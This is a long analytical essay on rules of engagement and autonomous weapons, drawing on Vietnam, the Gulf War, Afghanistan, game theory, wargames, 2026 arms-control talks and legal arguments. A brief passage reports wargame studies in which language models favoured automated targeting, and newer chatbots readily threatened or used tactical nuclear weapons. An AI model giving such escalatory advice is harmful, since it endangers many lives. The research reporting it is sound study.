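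The Air Force put more of its effort into technology. By 1972 a handful of its F-4s carried Combat Tree, a device that could identify MiGs up to 110 km away by picking up signals from their transponders. If the crew was also certain that no friendly aircraft was in front of them, they were allowed to fire without seeing the target.

One such shot was long disputed. On 29 July 1972 the crew of an F-4 with the call sign Cadillac 1 fired two Sparrows at an aircraft they never saw. Seconds later another F-4, Trigger 4, was on fire nearby. A researcher later thought it highly probable that Cadillac 1 had hit Trigger 4. But Harmer and Anderegg's team synchronised tape recordings from five cockpits and concluded that a MiG had shot it down, about 11 seconds after the second Sparrow exploded. On the way out, Cadillac 1's pilot mistook some American F-4s for MiGs and manoeuvred to attack them, but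 he recognised them before he was in a position to fire.

### Long-range shots in the 1991 Gulf War

Coalition pilots shot down 33 Iraqi planes in the 1991 war, and CSBA counts 16 of those kills, or 48 percent, as beyond visual range. The share in Vietnam was about 1 percent. Higby regards only five of the 16 as certain, because the official history doesn't make clear whether the missiles fired at long range were the ones that hit. Even five would be more than the total from all earlier wars for which he found reliable data.

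Commanders still required identification. A pilot could fire at any aircraft that the crew of an AWACS, a large radar plane, had declared hostile. Otherwise the pilot needed two independent sources of identification. Only the F-15C could supply both by itself, because it could query another aircraft's IFF (identification friend or foe) set and its radar could recognise an aircraft's type from its spinning engine blades. AWACS crews could often watch an Iraqi aircraft take off from its base, which was better evidence of its nationality than a glimpse of its wings.

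This worked well. On the first day, the coalition flew more than 1,300 combat missions into Iraqi airspace, while Iraqi fighters flew about 100 sorties. If 5 percent of identification friend or foe (IFF) sets failed, an aircraft that didn't answer an IFF signal was nearly as likely to be friendly as Iraqi. Yet no coalition pilot shot down another coalition aircraft during the war.

The Navy's F-14 carried the Phoenix missile, which could reach more than 185 km, but its crew had no reliable way to tell that a distant aircraft was Iraqi. Commanders therefore gave F-15s most of the patrols likely to meet Iraqi fighters, and the F-14's only kill was a helicopter that its crew hit with a Sidewinder.

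It is tempting to credit the looser rule with the coalition's success, but missiles had also improved a great deal. CSBA gives these success rates, using only Air Force shots for 1991:

| Missile | 1965–68 | 1972–73 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | 8% | 11% | 51% |
| Sidewinder | 16% | 19% | 67% |

The Sparrow's 1991 figure overstates its success because it counts hits, and two missiles sometimes hit the same aircraft or its debris. Higby counts 23 kills from the same 67 shots, which is 34 percent and about four times the rate of 1965–68. The Sidewinder's rate also rose about fourfold, although this short-range missile gained little from permission to fire beyond visual range. Most of the Sparrow's improvement therefore probably also came from better electronics, better training and weaker opponents.

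A rough calculation limits how large each effect could have been. If the 67 Sparrows had done no better than Sparrows did over Vietnam, they would have brought down about six aircraft instead of 23. The looser rule can account for at most the 16 long-range kills, and probably far fewer, because pilots would have caught some of those aircraft a minute later at close range. The two effects also depend on each other, since permission to fire at long range adds few kills if the missile nearly always misses.

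Higby doubts that the success would carry over to a harder war. Iraqi pilots took no evasive action when a radar locked on to them, and the coalition had such superiority that AWACS planes could stay in the air all the time. In January 1999 American pilots fired six radar-guided missiles at two Iraqi MiG-25s, and all six missed.

A requirement to identify targets by eye does not always prevent mistakes either. In April 1994 two American F-15 pilots flew past two helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. The helicopters were US Army Black Hawks, and all 26 people aboard died. The pilots had first checked IFF (identification friend or foe), and the crew of an AWACS radar plane was supervising the area.

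### Afghanistan after the 2009 directive

In May 2009 American aircraft bombed the Afghan village of Garani during a long firefight and killed at least 26 civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009). An American investigation found the strikes lawful but recommended putting more weight on avoiding civilian deaths. General Stanley McChrystal took command of American and NATO forces in Afghanistan in June, and in July he restricted air strikes.

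The U.S. Air Force's *Directive Re-emphasizes Protecting Afghan Civilians* quotes McChrystal's order to "scrutinize and limit" close air support against houses and other places where civilians were likely to die. A military spokesman told the Los Angeles Times (2009) that the aim was to reserve such strikes for troops in imminent danger of being overrun. Soldiers whose lives were at risk could still defend themselves. McChrystal argued that the coalition could win its battles and still lose the war by turning Afghans against it.

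The United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted the civilians whom each side killed, and the website iCasualties counted coalition deaths.

| Deaths | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed by coalition and Afghan government forces | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| Of these, in air strikes | 552 | 359 | 171 |
| Civilians killed by insurgents | 1,160 | 1,630 | 2,080 |
| Coalition troops | 295 | 521 | 711 |

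Air strikes in Afghanistan killed 69 percent fewer civilians in 2010 than in 2008, although coalition aircraft released about 5,000 weapons in each year. Civilian deaths fell from about 11 per 100 weapons to between 3 and 4, which suggests that commanders were choosing their strikes more carefully. McChrystal's directive can't account for the whole decline. It was the latest of many, according to the Pulitzer Center, and some of the 2009 decline came before he issued it in July. It changed little for British crews because the Royal Air Force already had similar rules, its commanders said in AIN's *ISAF Adopts UK Air Rules* (2009).

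Coalition deaths more than doubled over the same period. Critics blamed the directive, but the United States had also sent many more soldiers. Its force grew from a little over 30,000 at the end of 2008 to about 100,000 in late 2010, and its yearly deaths rose from 155 to 499. Both numbers roughly tripled, so the risk to each American soldier changed little. Many of the new troops went to Helmand and Kandahar, where the fighting was worst, which should have raised the risk even without the directive. Homemade bombs caused about half of the coalition's deaths, and air strikes seldom save the victims of such bombs. The totals in the table still can't rule out that the directive caused a smaller number of deaths, such as 30 a year.

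Stars and Stripes' *New, Clarified Rules Issued for Afghan Fight* reported soldiers' complaints that the rules restricted them too much. The best-known case is an ambush near the village of Ganjgal on 8 September 2009. American advisers and the Afghan troops with them called repeatedly for artillery, and officers at a nearby base refused most of the requests. Five Americans died, one of them weeks later from his wounds. Survivors blamed the new rules, but military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the battalion's headquarters. The exception for self-defence should have covered troops in such danger, so the written rules probably allowed more force than the people applying them did, as on the Stark.

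Commanders came to see this as a wider problem. General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in 2010 and kept most of the restrictions, including a requirement to determine that no civilians were present before a strike. But American officials said some troops had avoided calling for aircraft even when it was appropriate, according to The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes*. DVIDS's *ISAF Commander Issues Updated Tactical Directive* reports that Petraeus's new directive barred lower commanders from tightening the rules further without his approval. This was sensible, because if each level of command adds a margin of safety, soldiers in an ambush may end up under tighter limits than any commander intended.

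### Whether killing civilians led to more attacks

McChrystal assumed that civilian deaths helped the insurgents. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* (2010), Condra, Felter and colleagues tested this with military records of more than 4,000 civilian casualties in Afghanistan between January 2009 and March 2010. They matched districts with similar trends in violence, then compared attacks after coalition forces had harmed civilians in one district but not the other. A typical incident led to six more insurgent attacks in an average-sized district over the next six weeks.

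Condra and colleagues attributed the increase in attacks to revenge because it was gradual and local. If villagers had stopped informing on insurgents, attacks should have risen almost at once. If propaganda had been the cause, attacks should have risen in other districts too.

Preventing six attacks may be only a weak reason to hold fire for a commander who cares only about coalition troops. Suppose, for illustration, that one insurgent attack in 50 kills a coalition soldier. Six attacks would then kill 0.12 soldiers on average, so this commander should refuse the strike only if refusing it adds less than 0.12 expected deaths among the troops. If the strike would kill two civilians and the commander values their lives equally, the limit rises to 2.12. The case for restraint therefore rests mostly on the civilians the strike would kill and only slightly on the attacks that restraint prevents.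 The attacks would matter somewhat more if one also counted the Afghan soldiers and civilians they kill.

The same assumptions help explain why the yearly totals couldn't settle the argument. Coalition and Afghan government forces killed 388 fewer civilians in 2010 than in 2008. If each incident killed two civilians, that reduction would have prevented about 1,200 attacks and saved 23 coalition soldiers. Neither that benefit nor 30 additional coalition deaths would be visible in the totals.

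*Who Takes the Blame?* (Condra and Shapiro, 2012) studied Iraq using press-based counts of civilian deaths and military records of attacks from 2004 to 2009. It followed each district from week to week, so lasting differences between districts, such as terrain, could not produce the result. Attacks rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents did. However, coalition killings had no such effect in religiously mixed districts, and insurgent killings had none in Sunni districts, where the insurgency was most popular.

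The 2010 paper found no reaction in Iraq like the one in Afghanistan. The two results are compatible if Iraqis mostly reacted within days, by giving or withholding information, while the Afghan reaction built up over weeks. Shaver and Shapiro later found direct evidence that Iraqis reacted through information, in records of tips to coalition forces. Fewer tips came in after the coalition killed civilians, and more after insurgents did.

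Civilian deaths don't occur at random, which weakens all of these studies. A large offensive may kill civilians in its first week and provoke fighting for the next five. Comparing districts with identical histories doesn't solve this problem if only one of them is about to see an offensive. The studies also measure the effect of killing civilians rather than the effect of rules that prevent those deaths, and such rules may let armed insurgents escape. Nobody knows whether a family would react to an autonomous weapon's mistake as it would to a pilot's.

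Some research, however, suggests that harming civilians does not always backfire militarily, though firing at villages indiscriminately is illegal whatever it achieves. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar villages that it had not. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others.

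Lyall's working paper on Afghanistan, *Bombing to Lose?*, more directly challenges the case for the directive. It covers nearly 23,000 air strikes and low passes meant to frighten insurgents between 2006 and 2011. Insurgent attacks increased for at least 90 days after an air strike, and whether the strike had killed civilians made little difference. Lyall suggests that insurgents were trying to show local people that they were still strong. If so, the coalition could have reduced attacks by bombing less but not by bombing more carefully. It released about as many weapons in 2010 as in 2008, so the directive would have done little to make troops safer, though it would have saved hundreds of civilians.

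### Where restraint cost most

The 1991 air war is fairly consistent with the view that restraint reduces combat effectiveness most when targets are clearly military and time is short. A return to identification by sight could have reduced the coalition's kills by up to half, and pilots had other ways to avoid hitting their own side. Afghanistan fits less well with the view that restraint can help a force that needs the support of civilians. The restrictions there very probably saved civilians, but their military benefit was modest at best.

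Vietnam doesn't fit this pattern, because requiring crews to identify aircraft by sight seems to have prevented few missile kills, even though the jets fighting near Hanoi were nearly all military and crews had only seconds to decide. Knowing that an aircraft was military didn't justify firing, since it was probably American. The rule became a greater handicap as missiles and identification improved. A restriction that made sense for an F-4 in 1967 would have been excessive for an F-15 in the 1991 Gulf War, though it still made sense for an F-14 in that war. Applying the same rule in every situation would have been a mistake, as it would be with a weapon's confidence threshold.

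Ganjgal is difficult for a different reason. The coalition needed the villagers' support, but its troops also needed help within minutes. McChrystal's directive made an exception for such cases and relied on people on the spot to recognise when it applied. In Ganjgal they had the chance to do so but failed. An autonomous weapon under the same limit would need software that can tell when friendly troops are about to be overrun, or a working link to a person who can.

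## Whether restraint puts a military at a disadvantage

Governments that want looser limits on autonomous weapons often argue that a military that requires human approval for every attack will lose to a rival whose weapons attack by themselves. Whether they are right depends on how much a military gains by delegating attacks to machines and how much it suffers when the machines make mistakes.

### A payoff table for two rivals

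The pessimistic version of this argument is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by abandoning restraint, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had kept to it. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic dilemmas for testing AI models, includes one about a defence minister who must choose between verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and rapid deployment while a rival faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast chose deployment.

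Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose either to require human approval for their weapons' attacks (restraint) or to let the weapons attack without it (delegation). Let *g* be the military advantage a state gains if it alone delegates, and assume its rival loses the same amount. Let *d* be the harm a state's delegated weapons do to the state itself, such as through friendly fire or an unwanted crisis, and *e* the accidental harm they do to its rival. The table uses illustrative values of 3 for *g* and 1 each for *d* and *e*, with A's result first in each cell.

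| | B restrains | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| A delegates | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

If B restrains its weapons, A gets 2 by delegating and 0 by restraining its own. If B delegates, A gets −2 by delegating and −4 by restraining. A therefore delegates whatever B does, and so does B for the same reason. Each gets −2, when both would have got 0 by restraining their weapons.

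A gains *g* − *d* by delegating, whatever B does, so the trap exists only if *g* is greater than *d*. The harm to the rival makes the outcome worse but doesn't affect a state's choice, because the rival bears it. If the weapons were so unreliable that *d* was 4, A would lose 1 by delegating, and restraint would be the better choice even if B delegated. In that case A would be at −4, and copying B would lower that to −5.

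The result changes again if falling behind hurts more than being ahead helps. Suppose a state gains 1 from delegating alone, loses 3 from being the only one to restrain, and loses 2 from its own accidents if it delegates. A then does best by doing whatever B does. These payoffs may well describe a state that doesn't plan to attack anyone but fears losing. Game theorists call this situation a stag hunt, and both sides will keep to restraint if each is confident enough that the other will.

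These values differ from weapon to weapon. A ship's gun that has to wait for approval loses chances to fire at incoming missiles, so *g* is large, and *d* is small over an empty sea. Waiting for approval to attack a building loses almost nothing because the building will still be there the next day, so *g* is close to zero. Whether autonomy gives a military an advantage therefore depends on the weapon and the target.

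The advantage of autonomy counts only if there is a war, whereas an accident can happen in any crisis and may start a war. If a crisis has a 10 percent chance of turning into war, an advantage worth 3 in wartime is worth 0.3 on average beforehand, which is less than a loss of 1 from an accident. A state in that position should build the autonomous mode but leave it off until the fighting starts.

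### Washington, London and NATO

The Pentagon revised the US military's targeting doctrine in April 2026. According to Bloomberg News, a new chapter on the future says that the speed of warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It says that a human in the loop currently initiates actions, and envisions systems in which AI would do so while people monitor.

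That chapter is a forecast and doesn't authorise any weapon. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. But the Pentagon is reorganising to use far more drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027, with a mission that includes cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers and "winning the cost exchange". Such a force will run short of people to approve attacks long before it runs out of drones, so the pressure to delegate those decisions will grow even if the doctrine doesn't change again.

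Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In late May 2026 the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reported that ministers were re-examining the principle that people should always choose the targets. Al Carns, then the armed forces minister, said there must be a human in the loop but that Britain needed to be able to remove the human when required, "because our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". His position is close to building weapons with an autonomous mode and keeping it off until it is needed.

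Carns insisted that his view was consistent with existing policy, and it may have been, because "involvement" does not clearly mean choosing every target. He pointed out that some British missiles already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them. An earlier British government had already made the argument about less scrupulous rivals. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting 'responsibly' on military AI* quotes it as saying that potential adversaries "are unlikely to be as responsible".

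The government has changed since Carns spoke, but spending on autonomous systems continues. War on the Rocks' *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026) reports that Britain's new investment plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to them by 2030. Britain has not formally dropped its requirement for human involvement. After the Geneva conference in November, defence minister Luke Pollard told Parliament that the requirement still applies to weapons which detect, select and engage targets, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

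The Financial Times described a growing debate inside NATO over whether Western forces must relax such constraints to compete. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that a senior American special operations officer had called for caution, urging troops to make sure that AI uses force only where people want it used.

### What Russia and China say and do

Russia accepts that human control matters, but it told the September session that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, according to the United Nations transcript. In November its delegate Konstantin Vorontsov said existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and does not need updating, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, told the newspaper that Moscow also fears a treaty on "killer robots" would cover highly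 automated systems that are already in service.

Russian practice appears looser than these statements. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July had no antenna, so nobody could have stopped it after launch. The Financial Times also reports that Russia is thought to use Lancet drones that strike autonomously, though it is unclear how much people are involved. So Carns's remark is at least partly right about Russia.

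It is harder to apply to China, which welcomed the September text and said it supports the continued development of rules. RBC-Ukraine, summarising The Guardian's account of the November conference, lists China among the states that backed a new protocol or were ready to back one. At the conference, the American delegation said that Xi Jinping and Donald Trump had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons at the APEC summit.

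China's support may commit it to very little. In a 2022 working paper for the same talks, it described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as ones that, among other things, nobody can stop once started and that learn beyond what people expect. A drone with a working stop switch would not fit that description. Breaking Defense reports that China and the United States both plan to deploy large numbers of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft in the Pacific. Foreign governments can count those craft but can't easily tell what their software will attack.

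### Why an unrestrained rival proves little

A rival's decision to delegate attacks to machines doesn't show that delegation works. In the payoff table, A gains the same amount by delegating whether or not B delegates, and a weapon's reliability doesn't depend on whether the enemy has one too. Russia's drone in Zaporizhzhia flew into a wall. The drones that helped Russia in Kursk were controlled by a pilot through a cable until impact.

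A ship's crew has 80 seconds to stop an incoming missile, whether a pilot or a computer launched it. The missile's speed justifies automatic fire even if the enemy keeps humans in control of its own weapons. However, a rival that needs fewer operators can send more drones at once, which makes automatic defence more valuable. This is a good reason to loosen limits on guns that shoot down drones, but a much weaker reason to loosen them on weapons that hunt for vehicles or people.

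A military can also lose allies through accidents. On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member that supports Ukraine. Kyiv blamed Russian electronic interference. According to the Financial Times, Latvian officers discussed the theory that the drones were aimed at a Russian oil facility and locked on to the Latvian one by mistake, possibly after jamming had confused them. If jamming did confuse them, it contributed to the error as well as being a reason to use autonomous drones. Nobody has confirmed this theory, and jamming could also have diverted drones that couldn't choose their own targets.

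American leaders may well restrain themselves for such reasons. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center predicts that they will limit autonomous weapons if China blockades Taiwan, because of the risk of escalation and because nobody can see how advanced AI models reach their decisions. CSET's *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* warns that troops may instead use a system too early because they don't understand how it can fail. It gives the example of uncrewed boats used for deception in the South China Sea, where the other side might mistake the deception for an attack.

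Speed creates a further problem, because automated weapons may react to one another before any political leader hears of the first shot. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) cites the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, who compares this to the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs reacting to each other took nearly 9 percent off the Dow Jones within minutes. The Dow recovered in less than an hour, but a sunk ship is a permanent loss. If two ships' automated defences exchanged fire every five seconds while leaders conferred for 20 minutes, there would be time for 240 exchanges, and the ships would run out of missiles long before the leaders decided anything.

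Each side in a war can make its own guns pause after a few shots until an officer orders more, although no one can halt both sides the way a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone. Each pause delays fire by a few seconds in a real attack, but in a false alarm it stops at least one side's fire.

An AI system can escalate a conflict even when it works correctly. Keating describes a scenario from Stephen Herzog, a nonproliferation scholar, in which the United States tries to launch a conventional long-range missile at a target in China and the launch fails. An AI system managing the battle then picks the best replacement, a submarine just off the Chinese coast. The choice is militarily sound, but it leaves China seconds rather than minutes to work out whether it is under nuclear attack. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment adds that if better AI let the United States quickly win a war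 over Taiwan, China might feel pressure to use nuclear weapons at once. A large *g* can therefore be dangerous even for the side that has it.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* objects that many warnings about AI and escalation rest on strong negative assumptions about the effects of uncertainty. The objection is fair, because a leader who doesn't know how a weapon will behave may keep it out of the crisis altogether, as the Belfer Center paper predicts.

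### Evidence from wargames

No two major powers have fought each other with large numbers of autonomous weapons, so researchers have turned to wargames, in which people play the decision-makers in an invented crisis. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) drew its findings from one game about a conventional conflict between forces with AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Crewed systems also seemed to deter an opponent better than uncrewed ones. According to the study, machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals of de-escalation.

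RAND's players also switched their weapons between levels of autonomy to show resolve. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, imagined President Kennedy enforcing the 1962 blockade of Cuba with a system programmed to fire on any ship that tried to pass. Soviet leaders who doubted that Kennedy would give the order to fire might still have believed that the system would. But such a threat works only if the other side can see that the system is set to fire autonomously and trusts that nobody will change the setting. To show resolve, a state that plans to keep its autonomous mode off until war begins may also turn it on during a crisis, when an accident would do the most damage.

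One exploratory game shows that such escalation can happen, but not how likely it is. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) reports a larger and more controlled game, with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. The teams advised the US president during a confrontation between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. Their orders were to protect American lives first, then protect the ships, and then avoid escalation.

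In the first move, each team recommended rules of engagement for a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied whether they described the weapon as accurate and its crew as well trained. In the second move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired, causing casualties among the Chinese crews. The teams then had to respond to a China that was either escalating or trying to preserve the status quo.

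China's behaviour affected the teams' choices in the second move, whereas the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect on their choices in the first. If experts really do give reliability so little weight, they could easily approve a weapon whose *d* exceeds its *g*. But each comparison had only about 24 teams on a side, so the game could reliably detect only very large effects, of roughly 40 percentage points for an option that half the teams would otherwise choose.

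Keating took part in a newer version at Stanford's Hoover Institution in the autumn of 2025. The players, congressional-style staffers and China specialists from both American parties, acted as senior Chinese military leaders. They could switch on an AI hub that coordinated the defences of every Chinese ship in the area and had been 95 percent accurate in tests. All the groups kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. In Keating's group, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans, and the crisis came close to war.

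The misfires in both games were scripted, so they aren't evidence of how often such weapons fail or whether human approval prevents failures. The players' caution is more informative, because if delegating were obviously the better choice whatever the rival did, some of the groups should have chosen it. But the players were in a Washington conference room and didn't risk losing shipmates while they waited for approval, so they may have been more cautious than a crew in combat would be.

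CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a less alarming result from crisis games run as a randomised trial in early 2023. The games varied how far a rival power had integrated AI, but this had no observable effect on the players' strategies, which still combined diplomacy, economic pressure and other tools. The result is compatible with RAND's, because knowing that a rival has advanced AI is different from having both sides' weapons fire at each other automatically.

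Language models have also played these games, which matters if armed forces start taking their advice. In Lamparth and colleagues' study, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to use the AI weapon for automated targeting, but also more likely to hold fire unless fired upon. Keating cites a February 2026 study from King's College London in which newer chatbots readily threatened and used tactical nuclear weapons. Other researchers have found that suitable prompts produce less escalatory advice, so these results depend partly on the instructions a model receives.

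### Agreed limits and the talks of 2026

If both states in the payoff table restrain their weapons, each gets 0 instead of −2, so an agreement could remove the disadvantage of restraining alone. But A would still gain 2 by cheating while B complied. If being caught would lower A's payoff by 5, through sanctions or retaliation, A should comply only if the chance of being caught is above 40 percent. In the stag hunt, with the figures given earlier and an *e* of 1, A should restrain its weapons even without a penalty, as long as it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

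Governments made some progress towards an agreement on 4 September 2026, when the expert group in Geneva adopted its text. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or strengthen it. Instead, according to RBC-Ukraine, American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours on amendments and removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified military targets before a strike. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The United States called the paragraphs on control and judgement a critical advance.

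The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol within a year, and more than 100 states wanted some kind of new law. Russia, the United States and Israel considered binding limits premature, according to Kommersant, and Britain, Turkey, South Korea and Japan were sceptical. RBC-Ukraine also lists France and Germany as opponents of a binding treaty, though France had said in September that it could accept a mandate to negotiate an instrument.

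On 21 November the conference told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 and to recommend whether it should be binding. Any one of the convention's 128 members can block a decision, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, so the states that most want to avoid restrictions have a veto. Treaty supporters have a majority in a UN General Assembly committee, where 163 states backed a resolution in October calling for negotiations, according to the Red Cross statement quoted by Anews.

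Those states could write a treaty without Russia and the United States. It might stigmatise the weapons and would bind its members, but a country that borders Russia would still face the problem in the payoff table. Such a country could gain more from a weak agreement that includes the main rivals than from a strong one without them, provided it can tell whether they comply.

### Checking whether a rival complies

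Inspectors can count missiles or look for a uranium plant, but an autonomous weapon may differ from a remotely controlled one only in its software, which an army can install in minutes. The September definition makes inspection harder because it depends on what a system can do. A drone that only steers itself towards a target its pilot chose may carry the same camera and processor as one that picks its own. An inspector would have to examine the code to tell them apart. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated in September that nothing in the text should require states to share source code or training data. Other states have the same reason to refuse, since a rival could use knowledge of how a weapon recognises tanks to hide its own.

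Even full access might not let inspectors verify compliance with an arms control agreement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no current method can verify whether an advanced AI model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It concludes that nobody could realistically enforce an arms control agreement between states that rely on such models. That conclusion is too strong, because inspectors don't have to predict a model's decisions to check how many weapons a state has or where it has put them.

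Rules about visible behaviour are easier to verify than rules about software. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game about American and Chinese drone fleets in the Pacific. According to Breaking Defense, the experts who played it favoured American leadership on safety protocols even if China did not agree to them. A rule that uncrewed boats keep a set distance from foreign warships, for example, would reduce collisions for the side that follows it, and anyone with radar could see who broke it. CNAS (2024) notes that two countries can usually agree on such norms more easily than a large group can, but that like-minded groups can create "islands" of agreement that influence others.

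Investigators can also check for violations by examining wreckage. Ukrainian experts found the targeting code of the Zaporizhzhia drone in its onboard computer. Suppose investigators recover a readable computer from one drone in 50. A state that secretly used 100 banned drones would have an 87 percent chance of leaving evidence, and one that used five would have a 10 percent chance. Investigators would therefore probably catch a state that cheated enough to matter in a war, but only after the drones had started attacking. The state could still claim that it had never switched the software on.

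## The arguments for and against requiring meaningful human control

Even if states found a way to verify limits on autonomous weapons, they could still disagree about the purpose of those limits. Some people want human control because they expect it to prevent wrongful deaths. Others think attackers owe human control to the people they attack, however many deaths it prevents. Much of the debate goes wrong because one side responds to an argument the other side never made.

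### Legal judgements

Critics of autonomous weapons argue that only a person can make the judgements that international humanitarian law requires, such as who is a civilian and how much civilian harm would be excessive. Human Rights Watch gave the example of two children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. It argued that a soldier could recognise the game, but an autonomous weapon might detect only two armed people and a third running towards it.

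Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), replies that the law depends less on inferring people's intentions than critics think. If the guns are visibly toys, shooting the children is unlawful whatever they intend, and distinguishing toys from real guns is an object recognition task. Similarly, the law protects a soldier who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, usually by raising both hands or waving a white flag, and software can learn to recognise those gestures. Heller concedes that a person would understand the scene better than a machine if the guns looked real and the mother's shouts didn't clarify the situation.

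His reply works less well for the wounded. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, warns in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* that a combatant may surrender or be wounded after someone activates the weapon but before it fires. A man lying unconscious behind a wall is no longer a lawful target, even though he can't signal surrender.

Proportionality is harder to automate. Armed forces already have methods for estimating civilian harm, which engineers could build into a weapon. But the military advantage of destroying one tank depends on what else is happening in the battle. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar who defends autonomous weapons, thought in 2013 that software was unlikely to assess that advantage well in the near future. Soldiers aren't obviously good at judging proportionality either. Heller points out that a cruise missile can fly for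 15 minutes after its crew has judged the attack proportionate, and civilians may arrive in the meantime.

So the law requires a person to make these judgements, but not necessarily at the moment of firing. How early the person can make them depends on how quickly the facts may change. A judgement that no civilians are nearby may still hold after an hour on the open sea, but may be wrong within a minute in a town.

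In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) also argue that a person should act as a fail-safe during the attack because machines and people make different mistakes. In tests, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon with a better overall record than soldiers could therefore still attack something that any soldier would have spared. The argument is weaker when the person sees only the software's label for the target.

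### Answering for a wrongful death

If an autonomous weapon kills a group of policemen because its software confuses their uniforms with those of soldiers, a court may be unable to convict anyone of a war crime. A conviction requires that the person intended the deaths, knew they would follow or, in some cases, recklessly ignored the risk. The officer who launched the weapon may not have known about the fault, and the programmers, testers and manufacturer can each say that someone else made the decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that compensation from the state would not make up for the lack of a conviction, because it repairs harm but does not condemn what an individual did, as criminal punishment does.

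The example of the policemen comes from Heller, who uses it to argue the opposite. When many people help build and launch a weapon, he says, there is a better chance that at least one of them knew about the fault. He also points out that the law leaves the same gap when people make mistakes. A soldier who destroys an ambulance, honestly believing it is a tank, has committed no war crime, even if the mistake was grossly negligent.

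Autonomous weapons could widen or narrow the accountability gap, depending on how it is measured. Suppose soldiers make 20 wrongful attacks and courts can convict someone for 5 of them, while weapons doing the same job make 8 and courts can convict nobody. The share of wrongful attacks for which nobody can be convicted rises from 75 to 100 percent, but their number falls from 15 to 8. Heller cares about how often wrongful attacks happen, so he would prefer the weapons, but someone who thinks a state must be able to punish grave wrongs might not. The number may also rise above 8, because commanders have less reason to be careful if they know that nobody will be held responsible for a weapon's mistakes.

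Governments could narrow the accountability gap without requiring a person to approve each attack. They could make a named officer responsible for every launch and for the limits on area, duration and targets, and punish reckless choices. The accountability argument therefore supports requiring a responsible person, but gives little reason to make that person watch the weapon.

### Dignity and mercy

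Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, argued that a person must "decide afresh" each time whether to use lethal force. He thought a machine could not make that decision adequately, even if it was more accurate than a person. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that killing someone in war is compatible with respecting them only if the killer acknowledges them as a person, which a weapon cannot do.

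Heller answers that people choose the kinds of target and the software applies their rules, so the weapon doesn't decide anything. He adds that if it is undignified to be killed by someone who doesn't know whom they are killing, then much of modern warfare is undignified too. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, searches for any submarine within range. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet knows nothing about the individual people below, who can't tell whether a person or a computer aimed the bomb.

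Supporters of the dignity argument can reply that a bomber crew is at least able to refuse. During the Second World War, British soldiers at Anzio in Italy saw a German who was enjoying the spring weather and didn't know they could shoot him. They discussed whether to kill him and decided to scare him away instead. Their sergeant disapproved, because the German could now tell his comrades where the British trenches were. Heller, who takes the story from the philosopher Michael Walzer, has some sympathy for the sergeant, because a spared enemy may kill someone later. But the soldiers had considered the man as a person before they chose, while a weapon programmed to attack German uniforms would have fired.

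The law allowed the soldiers to shoot, so using a machine instead would have removed only the chance of mercy, which the law doesn't require. That chance is real in close combat, small when a gunner fires at a map reference, and absent when the target is an incoming missile. The dignity argument therefore counts heavily against weapons that target people on foot and hardly at all against a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. Anyone who applies it to every autonomous weapon needs to explain why artillery crews may kill people they never see.

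### A Ranger's mistake
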